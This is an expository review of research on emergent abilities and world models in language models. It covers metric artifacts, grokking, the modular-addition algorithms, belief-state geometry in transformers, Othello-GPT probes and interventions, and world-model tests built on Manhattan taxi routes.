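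"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on the choice of metric. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When outputs were scored by exact accuracy, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew, but it improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy.

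Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Most of the claimed cases used either exact string match or multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a rival 0.31 therefore scores zero, but a tiny shift toward the right option would earn it full marks. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen threshold.

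Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning that exact-match scoring might hide small improvements that compound. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the models' loss, which falls as they give the correct answer more probability, improved with size even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The multiple-choice argument at least partly addresses this point.

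Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the emergent abilities reported so far may be products of the analysis, not that language models can't have them. According to CSET, the US House Science Committee went further and wrote that they had "debunked" the earlier work. CSET also points out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since a model that almost performs a task may be little more useful than one that can't perform it at all. Researchers devised the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps, so it's uncertain whether such metrics can predict an ability in advance.

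### Thresholds in training loss and differences between runs

The scoring rule doesn't explain every threshold. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replaced model size on the horizontal axis with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They tested intermediate versions of their models on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. In addition to accuracy, they used the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that the model gives to the C options, averaged over N questions:

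Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives that option. With four options, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.75 and a perfect answer scores 0. All three measures improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain point. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not.

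Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA, a family of Google models. Du and colleagues' result shows that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a threshold. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks, and because Schaeffer and colleagues plot scores against scale while Du and colleagues plot them against loss.

The cause of the threshold is less clear. One possibility is that a model learns many facts before it learns to answer exam questions by choosing one of the listed options. Its score would then stay at chance until it acquired this last, fairly trivial skill.

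Performance on a task can also change quickly without affecting the overall loss much. As Ganguli and colleagues explain, any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. Suppose one token in 100,000 is part of an arithmetic problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 0.1. The average loss would fall by only about 0.00002, too little to see on a graph of overall loss.

Performance curves also vary between training runs that use the same settings but different random seeds, and so start from different parameters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that discontinuities persist as bimodal outcomes across seeds, meaning that runs fall into two groups instead of clustering around an average. The change in performance can still be gradual across all runs taken together.

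Suppose that every training run ends with an accuracy of either 5 or 95 per cent, and that the share of successful runs grows with model size from 10 to 30, 60 and 90 per cent. The average accuracy then rises smoothly, from 14 to 32, 59 and 86 per cent. But someone who trains only one model of each size will see a jump, and where it occurs will depend partly on luck. Large models are so expensive to train that the published curves show roughly one run per size.

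Scores that fall into two separate groups are better evidence of two different internal procedures than a jump in score between two model sizes. This evidence is still not conclusive, because all-or-nothing scoring can push the scores of moderately different networks towards 0 and 100 per cent. Checking whether the groups remain separate under a graded score would help.

### In-context learning as a common cause

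Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) question the reported abilities in another way. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, larger models are predictably better at in-context learning, which is the use of examples in a prompt. They also benefit more from instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. These two general improvements would explain success on many tasks that looked like separate abilities.

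The argument applies directly to Wei and colleagues' main curves, because the prompts included worked examples. Their results on instruction tuning fit it too. In one study, instruction tuning reduced the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, so training methods mattered as well as size.

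One reply to Lu and colleagues is that in-context learning itself depends on scale, as Berti and colleagues describe it. If so, Lu and colleagues have reduced the number of emergent abilities but have not shown that there are none. Whether in-context learning is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense depends on how smoothly it improves with scale.

If separate abilities reduce to in-context learning, that could support the case for emergent intelligence. A hundred abilities would suggest many separate procedures, whereas a single procedure that extracts a pattern from examples and applies it to many kinds of problem would be close to the reuse that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But "in-context learning" describes what models do, and they might do it through different mechanisms on different tasks, which performance curves can't rule out.

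### Why the shape of a curve leaves the mechanism open

Performance can rise sharply without a new representation, as in Krakauer and colleagues' example of a program that works only once it is complete. It can also rise smoothly without one, as addition shows. A model that stores a table of sums and a model that adds column by column can each produce either a sharp or a smooth rise.

Suppose training fills in the million entries of the table of three-digit sums in random order. The score on single sums equals the share of the table that is full, so it rises smoothly. If the test gives credit only for ten correct sums in a row, the score rises steeply, even though the model still only looks up sums in a table. The pass rate is about 0.1 per cent when the table is half full, 35 per cent when it is 90 per cent full, and 90 per cent when it is 99 per cent full.

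A network that adds each column correctly but ignores carries would get about 30 per cent of three-digit sums right, because 55 per cent of pairs of digits add up to less than ten and both the units and the tens must do so (0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30). Its score would jump to 100 per cent if it acquired the carry all at once, but would climb gradually if training strengthened the carry so that it overrode competing signals on more and more sums. Improvement can also be delayed, as in small networks that learn modular addition and generalize long after they have fitted their training data.

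In the GPT-3 family, a smooth curve accompanied a qualitative change. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested models of different sizes on naming the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished the two presidents. Yet the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with size. The largest models may have acquired a general representation of order or may have just stored two facts about presidents, and we can't determine which from the loss or the answers.

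*Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studies how Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, adds numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that does it well to have learned general rules, but they concluded that Gemma-2-2b had not learned them.

Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense. Their criteria are whether a model has a compact internal mechanism and whether it uses that mechanism. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the abilities that researchers had reported as emergent, and Berti and colleagues say that most of them have not been tested against these criteria.

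### Changes in performance and changes inside the network

Some researchers have therefore looked for a change in the network that accompanies a change in performance. They often call such a change a phase transition.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict the text of Shakespeare one character at a time, repeating the training from five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of correctly spelled words in the generated text rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, and the fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The training and validation losses showed no such break.

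Hong and Hong also divided the generated text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is 1 for random, independent events that follow a Poisson distribution. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and ended below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words started below 1 and approached 1. They interpret this reversal as a sign that the network reorganised internally.

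A rise in the probability that each word is correct would explain the reversal more simply. If that probability is p and words are independent of one another, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to mean is therefore 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The reversal would occur in any model that learned to spell, however gradually, so it adds little to the evidence from word lengths and vocabulary.

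All these measurements are of the generated text. Hong and Hong acknowledge that the connection to internal representations remains open, and that they tested only one small architecture on one dataset. Their results are a reason to inspect the network during those epochs, but we can infer little from them about large models, which use longer tokens and far more varied text.

Guth and Ménard found that the spectrum of a network's weights changed from exponential to scale-free, but this change may not be compression. For example, if the variation halves from each direction to the next, as in an exponential spectrum, four directions contain more than 90 per cent of it. If it falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on across 1,000 directions, as in a scale-free spectrum, reaching 90 per cent takes about 470. A scale-free network might still use its directions in a more orderly way, but the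 spectrum alone doesn't show that. The result also concerns a convolutional network, so it would have to be repeated in language models before it could support a claim about them.

Krakauer and colleagues single out *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), as a candidate for emergent capability. It concerns masked language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. During a brief period of training, some attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the models then developed grammatical abilities. When Chen and colleagues suppressed this linking during training, those abilities did not develop properly.

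This is much better evidence than a performance curve because the researchers identified a particular structure, and their manipulation suggests that the models needed it. According to Krakauer and colleagues, the structure also seems to permit a simpler description of the model. But the manipulation is less specific than swapping a carry in a finished network, because suppressing one structure throughout training can change what else the network learns. No one has yet shown, either, that knowing the grammatical links makes the other details of the activations unnecessary for predicting what the model does.

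The change happened during training, not between smaller and larger models, although Krakauer and colleagues present the study as support for emergence through scaling. The models were also far smaller than GPT-3 and were trained on a different task. The study therefore makes it plausible that large language models acquire some grammatical structure abruptly. Finding out whether arithmetic or exam-taking appears in the same way at larger sizes would require similar measurements inside those models.

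## Small networks whose mechanism has been read in full

When a network and its task are small enough, researchers can test every possible input and trace how the network computes each answer. The clearest example of mechanism compression comes from networks that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Other small networks learned to predict sequences generated by a hidden process. Mathematicians had already worked out the smallest summary of the past that an ideal predictor needs for this task.

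### Modular addition and the delayed jump

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Modular addition works the same way on a clock with any number of hours, called the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. A complete addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that 38 comes after 37, so the network can learn the order of the numbers only from the sums in its training data.

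Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of a table like this and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got almost all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of success on the other half until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get almost all of those right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization "grokking".

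Not every table led to grokking. With the operation x³ + xy² + y, the networks in effect memorized the answers and never generalized within the allotted training time, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the table.

A delayed jump is also poor evidence of a compact mechanism. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found the same delay in linear regression, which has no internal layers to reorganise (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks (*Omnigrok*, 2022).

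### How one network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,830 of them. The network soon fitted these, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to generalize to the rest. They then examined the trained network's weights and activations and found that it adds in three steps.

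The network first turns each number into a set of angles, one for each frequency. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the numbers would go once around the circle in order, and with k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn past the one before. The network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and represents each angle by its cosine and sine.

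It then adds the angles of the two numbers, using the identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

This handles the wrap-around because a full turn leaves an angle unchanged, so 150 and 37 have the same angle at every frequency.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 if c is correct and is smaller otherwise. The following table shows the scores of three candidates for 100 + 50, with all frequencies weighted equally.

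| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14 alone, 45 would score 0.998 and be almost impossible to distinguish from the right answer. The other frequencies rule it out.

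After the second step, the network has ten numbers that matter, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. They depend only on the sum, so all 113 pairs that add up to 37 modulo 113 produce the same ten numbers. The same trigonometric identities work for every pair, whereas a stored table would need a separate entry for each. Describing the procedure takes only the modulus, the five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry. The network has about 227,000 parameters, far more than the number of entries in the table.

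Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer's activations that feed these cosines and sines into the output, the loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also clearly hurt performance, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70 per cent.

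These experiments come close to a direct test of screening off. Once the ten variables are known, the remaining details don't help the network find the right answer, and slightly hinder it. The ten variables are enough to predict which answer the network gives, though the details still affect the exact scores, since the five-frequency formula leaves 5 per cent of the variation in them unexplained.

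The ten variables formed during training and account for the network's success, so they seem to meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard for an emergent capability. The cosines and sines are also a good example of what they call a novel basis.

### Gradual change before the jump

Knowing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much of it was already there. They used two measures:

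- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the output keeps only the five key frequencies. It falls as the trigonometric procedure improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when the output keeps everything except those frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

The network memorized the training sums during the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss on both the training sums and the test sums stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, because the network was gradually changing how it answered the training sums. Its performance on the test sums improved suddenly only after pass 9,400, when the general procedure was already in place and the memorized answers were disappearing.

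In this network, the jump in performance came from removing what was left of the old mechanism, and the new one had formed smoothly over thousands of passes. This supports Krakauer and colleagues' view that emergence need not be sudden. It also means the timing of a jump in performance can be a bad guide to when a representation formed.

These measures couldn't have predicted the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the trained network to learn which five frequencies to track, and they say they have no general way to predict when a change will occur.

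They think the main cause of the switch was weight decay, a training setting that steadily pulls every parameter towards zero. Their networks didn't generalize without it or some other form of regularization. It can't be the only possible cause, though, because Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay.

The review also describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which a memorizing mechanism competes with a general one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. Memorizing needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general mechanism needs weights of about the same size. Similarly, the table for ordinary addition grows with each sum added, while the column rule stays the same. With few enough examples, weight decay should therefore favour memorizing. Varma and colleagues confirmed this prediction by making networks that had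 generalized go back to memorizing, which they called "ungrokking".

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers on the same task, modular addition, with a modulus of 59. They call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the Clock. Some of their networks used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

The Clock and the Pizza both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, which involves multiplying cosines and sines. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both equal 1. The midpoints of these pairs, and of every other pair that adds up to 1, lie on the line through the centre that passes halfway between 12 and 1. Each possible answer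 has its own line.

The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The scores reflect this weakness:

Clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| × cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in one network and found that the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with only that circle and 91 per cent with three circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

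A network that uses the Clock procedure should be equally confident in the right answer whichever two numbers produced the sum. In a network that uses the Pizza procedure, the distance between the two numbers affects the scores even when the answer is correct.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the transformer's normal attention mechanism each network could use, and this affected which procedure it learned. Networks with little attention tended to learn the Pizza, while those above a fairly sharp threshold tended to learn the Clock. Networks on both sides of the threshold got every test sum right, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in mechanism.

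Some networks seem to have combined the two procedures, and most used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The criterion for a circle was strict, and many of these networks had unusually weak attention, so these aren't estimates for ordinary transformers. The networks without circles arranged their numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain their procedures. Since those networks also succeeded on sums that weren't in their training data, they must have learned more than a table of the training answers, but it isn't known how short their procedures are.

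Modular addition therefore has no single compressed representation, because different networks can represent it differently. If a task this simple has several solutions, a mechanism found in one large language model is weak evidence about the mechanism in another, even when their test scores are identical.

None of these networks shows emergent intelligence, because each learned a single operation. Nanda and colleagues' network reuses its five frequencies for 12,769 sums, but it has no second task to apply them to. Power and colleagues mention that the multiplication table for nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same as the addition table modulo 96 once the symbols are renamed. A network trained on both operations could in principle use the same circles for both, and researchers could check whether it did.

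### The smallest summary that predicts the future

In modular addition, it is obvious that the sum is the thing to represent. For a stream of text or other symbols, it is less obvious what a good predictor should retain from the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, give a general answer. They treat two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

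P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

They call each group of equivalent histories a causal state, using "causal" in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. They prove that once the causal state is known, the rest of the past adds nothing to a prediction of the future, which is the screening-off condition. They also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that every other summary that predicts as well stores more information.

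Krakauer and colleagues suggest that a language model might count as having a world model to the extent that it predicts well and demonstrably uses a minimum of information. Causal states define that minimum exactly, so researchers can compare it with what a network represents, but only on data whose source they know completely.

One such source is a hidden Markov process. It has a few hidden states, and at each step it moves from one to another with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol. An observer sees only the symbols. For example, a process might repeat the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or 1 chosen at random. Its hidden state is its position in the pattern.

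An observer who starts with no information gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it could be the fixed 1, or it could be a random symbol that happened to be 1. The first is twice as likely, so the observer now believes with probability 2/3 that the random symbol comes next and with probability 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also a 1, the fixed 0 is ruled out. The second 1 must have been random, and the observer knows the position for certain. In general, the observer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

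new P(state j) = Σᵢ P(state i) × P(emit x and move to j | state i) / P(x)

where x is the symbol just seen.

The observer sometimes has to track more than the probabilities of the next symbol. Before seeing anything, the observer gives 0 and 1 equal chances, and does the same after seeing 1, 0. If the next symbol is a 1, the probability that a 0 follows it is 2/3 for an observer who has seen only that 1, but 1/2 for one who has seen 1, 0, 1. An observer who had treated the two earlier situations as the same would make worse predictions one step later.

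### Finding the beliefs in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs inside small transformers. Their main process has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the ideal observer's belief after every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

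They trained a four-layer transformer only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the ideal beliefs. Under this map, the activations formed the same fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the sequences and tested it on the other 80. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent all the points to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't a product of the fitting.

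This linear probe couldn't have calculated the beliefs exactly from the raw input, because the ideal belief is not a weighted sum of the symbols seen so far. The network must therefore have done most of the computation.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer represented these states well across all its layers combined, but not in any single layer. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network retained distinctions that would matter only later in the sequence, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

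Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. They also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in this linear way. As with modular addition, the task alone doesn't determine the representation.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, went further and worked out how a one-layer transformer constructs the beliefs. Bayes' rule works through a sequence one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all positions in parallel. They found that attention starts from the belief that an observer would have with no information and adds a separate correction for each symbol:

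belief ≈ P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | symbol s) − P(state)]

The sum covers the symbols seen so far and gives older ones less weight. In one process that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, a symbol's influence was multiplied by 0.55 with each step into the past. The sum can only approximate Bayes' rule, because it treats each symbol as if the others had not been seen. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum but differed in shape from the correct one. The next part of the network then transformed it into the correct fractal, though the researchers could describe only roughly how.

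Their theory also predicted how many attention heads the network would need for some processes. In these processes, a symbol's influence should alternate between positive and negative as it recedes into the past. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should fail and two should succeed, one for each sign. The results matched this prediction. This is better evidence that the network uses the representation than a probe provides, because it links the representation to the network's weights and performance. An intervention that changed a belief and produced the predicted change in the output would be stronger evidence still.

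### Small enough to count as compressed?

The smallest summary that predicts perfectly may still be large. Shai and colleagues note that predicting data typically takes a much more complex mechanism than generating it, because a predictor has to work out which state the source is in. The process with the two random bits has 5 hidden states but 36 belief states, and the one with the fractal has 3 hidden states but infinitely many belief states. An ideal predictor of these processes may therefore seem unable to have the small set of internal variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

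Both representations are small if we count variables. The fractal has infinitely many points, but two numbers are enough to locate any of them in the triangle, just as temperature is a single variable that can take infinitely many values. Four numbers are enough for the 36 beliefs of the other process. The representations might not be small if we measure information, because if nearly every sequence leads to its own belief, a belief specified exactly is a complete record of the past. A real network has limited precision, so it cannot keep beliefs that are very close distinct.

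These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect that for text, or even for a board game, an exact belief would need more dimensions than the network's activations have. If so, a large model would have to discard some distinctions. The theory of causal states describes perfect prediction, so it does not by itself determine which distinctions the model should discard.

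## Whether sequence models recover the state behind the data: Othello, street maps and orbits

A network can learn to accurately predict the moves in a board game or the turns on a route without being given the board or the map. It might do this with a world model, which is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its training data, or it might rely on narrower regularities that are good enough for its predictions. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two possibilities in a board game, a city and simulated solar systems, where they know the correct state at every step.

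### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times after being placed, so working out the board from a transcript of the moves takes more than recording who played where.

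Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games drawn from a collection of about 140,000. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time when trained on random games, 5.17 per cent when trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent when untrained.

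To test for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen, so memorized games can't explain its accuracy.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Guessing "empty" every time would be wrong for 47 per cent of squares. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20 per cent, not much better than their 27 per cent on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe was wrong for only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The untrained network's activations also contain information about the moves, but the same kind of probe was wrong for about 26 per cent of squares there. The trained network, rather than the probe, must therefore have done most of the computation needed to get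 from the moves to the board.

To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported one disc differently, such as black instead of white at E6, and then let the network finish its computation. They compared its top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. On altered boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen those boards in training, so it was probably applying something like the rules of Othello to the edited board.

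In one example, the researchers changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because that layer still had access to the original moves. So they repeated the edit at every later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that editing a single layer also had some effect. It compares the activations to scratch paper that successive layers both write the board on and read it from.

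### Discs that are mine or yours

The linear probes did badly because Li and colleagues had trained them to read the wrong variable, whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead probed for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which rechecks several claims based on probes, reports that linear probes could read ownership more accurately than color.

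Labelling a disc black or white gives the same information as labelling it "mine" or "yours" if you know whose turn it is. But a linear probe can't convert one label into the other. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn, so no fixed weighting of ownership and turn gives the colour. When a probe fails, the network may still represent the information in a different form.

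*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also edited the model's activations. They pushed the activations for an empty square in the direction that represented the current player's discs, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. This edit is simpler than the one Li and colleagues used, so the change in moves is less likely to have come from a side effect.

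*How High Is 0.6?* adds a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A network could represent that board just by recording who played where, so only accuracy above this baseline is evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The evidence for a world model is strongest by this standard when the probe labels discs "mine" and "yours".

Passes also test whether the network tracks whose turn it is. A player with no legal move has to pass, but the transcript doesn't record it, so the same player moves twice in a row. The network's predicted move was still legal in 98.67 per cent of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall, so the network can't have been simply alternating between the two players.

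Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar. In modular addition, by contrast, small transformers arrived at several different representations. The similarity of the Othello features doesn't mean that the seven models compute the board in the same way.

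### How compressed the Othello computation is

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. The board is a coarse-graining of the transcript, because many orders of play lead to the same position. The board could be a good summary of the transcript even if the network needs a long list of rules to compute it.

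*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis by jylin04, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, concluded that the network uses many narrow rules that together give right answers, without one general procedure. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved at A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player already holds C4, then B4 changes colour.

The general rule of Othello fits in a sentence and covers every line on the board. Covering each line along which a new disc could trap others with its own rule would take about a thousand rules. That set would be much longer than the general rule but far shorter than a table of positions, and it would give the right board every time. A bag of heuristics can therefore be fairly compressed, just as the rules for adding two digits at a time are shorter than the full table of sums but longer than the column rule.

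Krakauer and colleagues cite the bag of heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has an emergent capability. That doubt is reasonable, but they also object that there is only weak evidence that the network relies on its representation of the board, which is hard to reconcile with the interventions. When Li and colleagues changed one disc in that representation, the network predicted almost exactly the moves that were legal on the new board, even for impossible boards. Krakauer and colleagues also call the representations "causally relevant" earlier in the paragraph where they make this objection.

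The interventions show that editing the network's internal board can determine its moves, but not that the network relies only on that board when nobody intervenes. Still, the evidence that the network uses the board is strong, and much stronger than the evidence that it computes the board efficiently.

### Testing whole continuations

A program can choose legal moves without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

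Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Two histories that end in the same state must allow the same continuations, and two that end in different states must allow different ones. This resembles the definition of a causal state, but it concerns which continuations are possible rather than how probable they are. The researchers count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

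Suppose a two-way street runs from west to east through four crossings, numbered 1 to 4, and a taxi starts at crossing 1. It can only go east (E) from crossing 1 and only west (W) from crossing 4, but it can go either way from crossings 2 and 3.

The histories E and EEW both end at crossing 2. If a network accepts the continuation EE after one but rejects it after the other, it has treated the same crossing as two different places. The compression score is the share of sampled states with no such disagreement.

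The histories E and EE end at crossings 2 and 3, which have the same legal next turns. A longer continuation can separate them, because a taxi can go east twice from crossing 2 but would run out of road from crossing 3. The true boundary between the two crossings is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from crossing 2 and illegal from crossing 3. Up to a length of four turns, it contains EE, EWEE and WEEE. The network's boundary is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after E and rejects after EE. The distinction test gives two numbers:

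recall = share of the true boundary that the network accepts only after E

precision = share of the network's boundary that is legal only from crossing 2

For example, suppose the network's boundary contains EE and EWW, and that it accepts EWEE and WEEE after both histories. It has found one of the three true continuations, EE, so its recall is 1/3. EWW is legal from both crossings, so the network's precision is 1/2. A network that couldn't tell the crossings apart at all would have a recall of zero.

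### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides to generate routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some transformers on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. For new pairs of origins and destinations, between 96 and 99 per cent of the transformers' routes were valid. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

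| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
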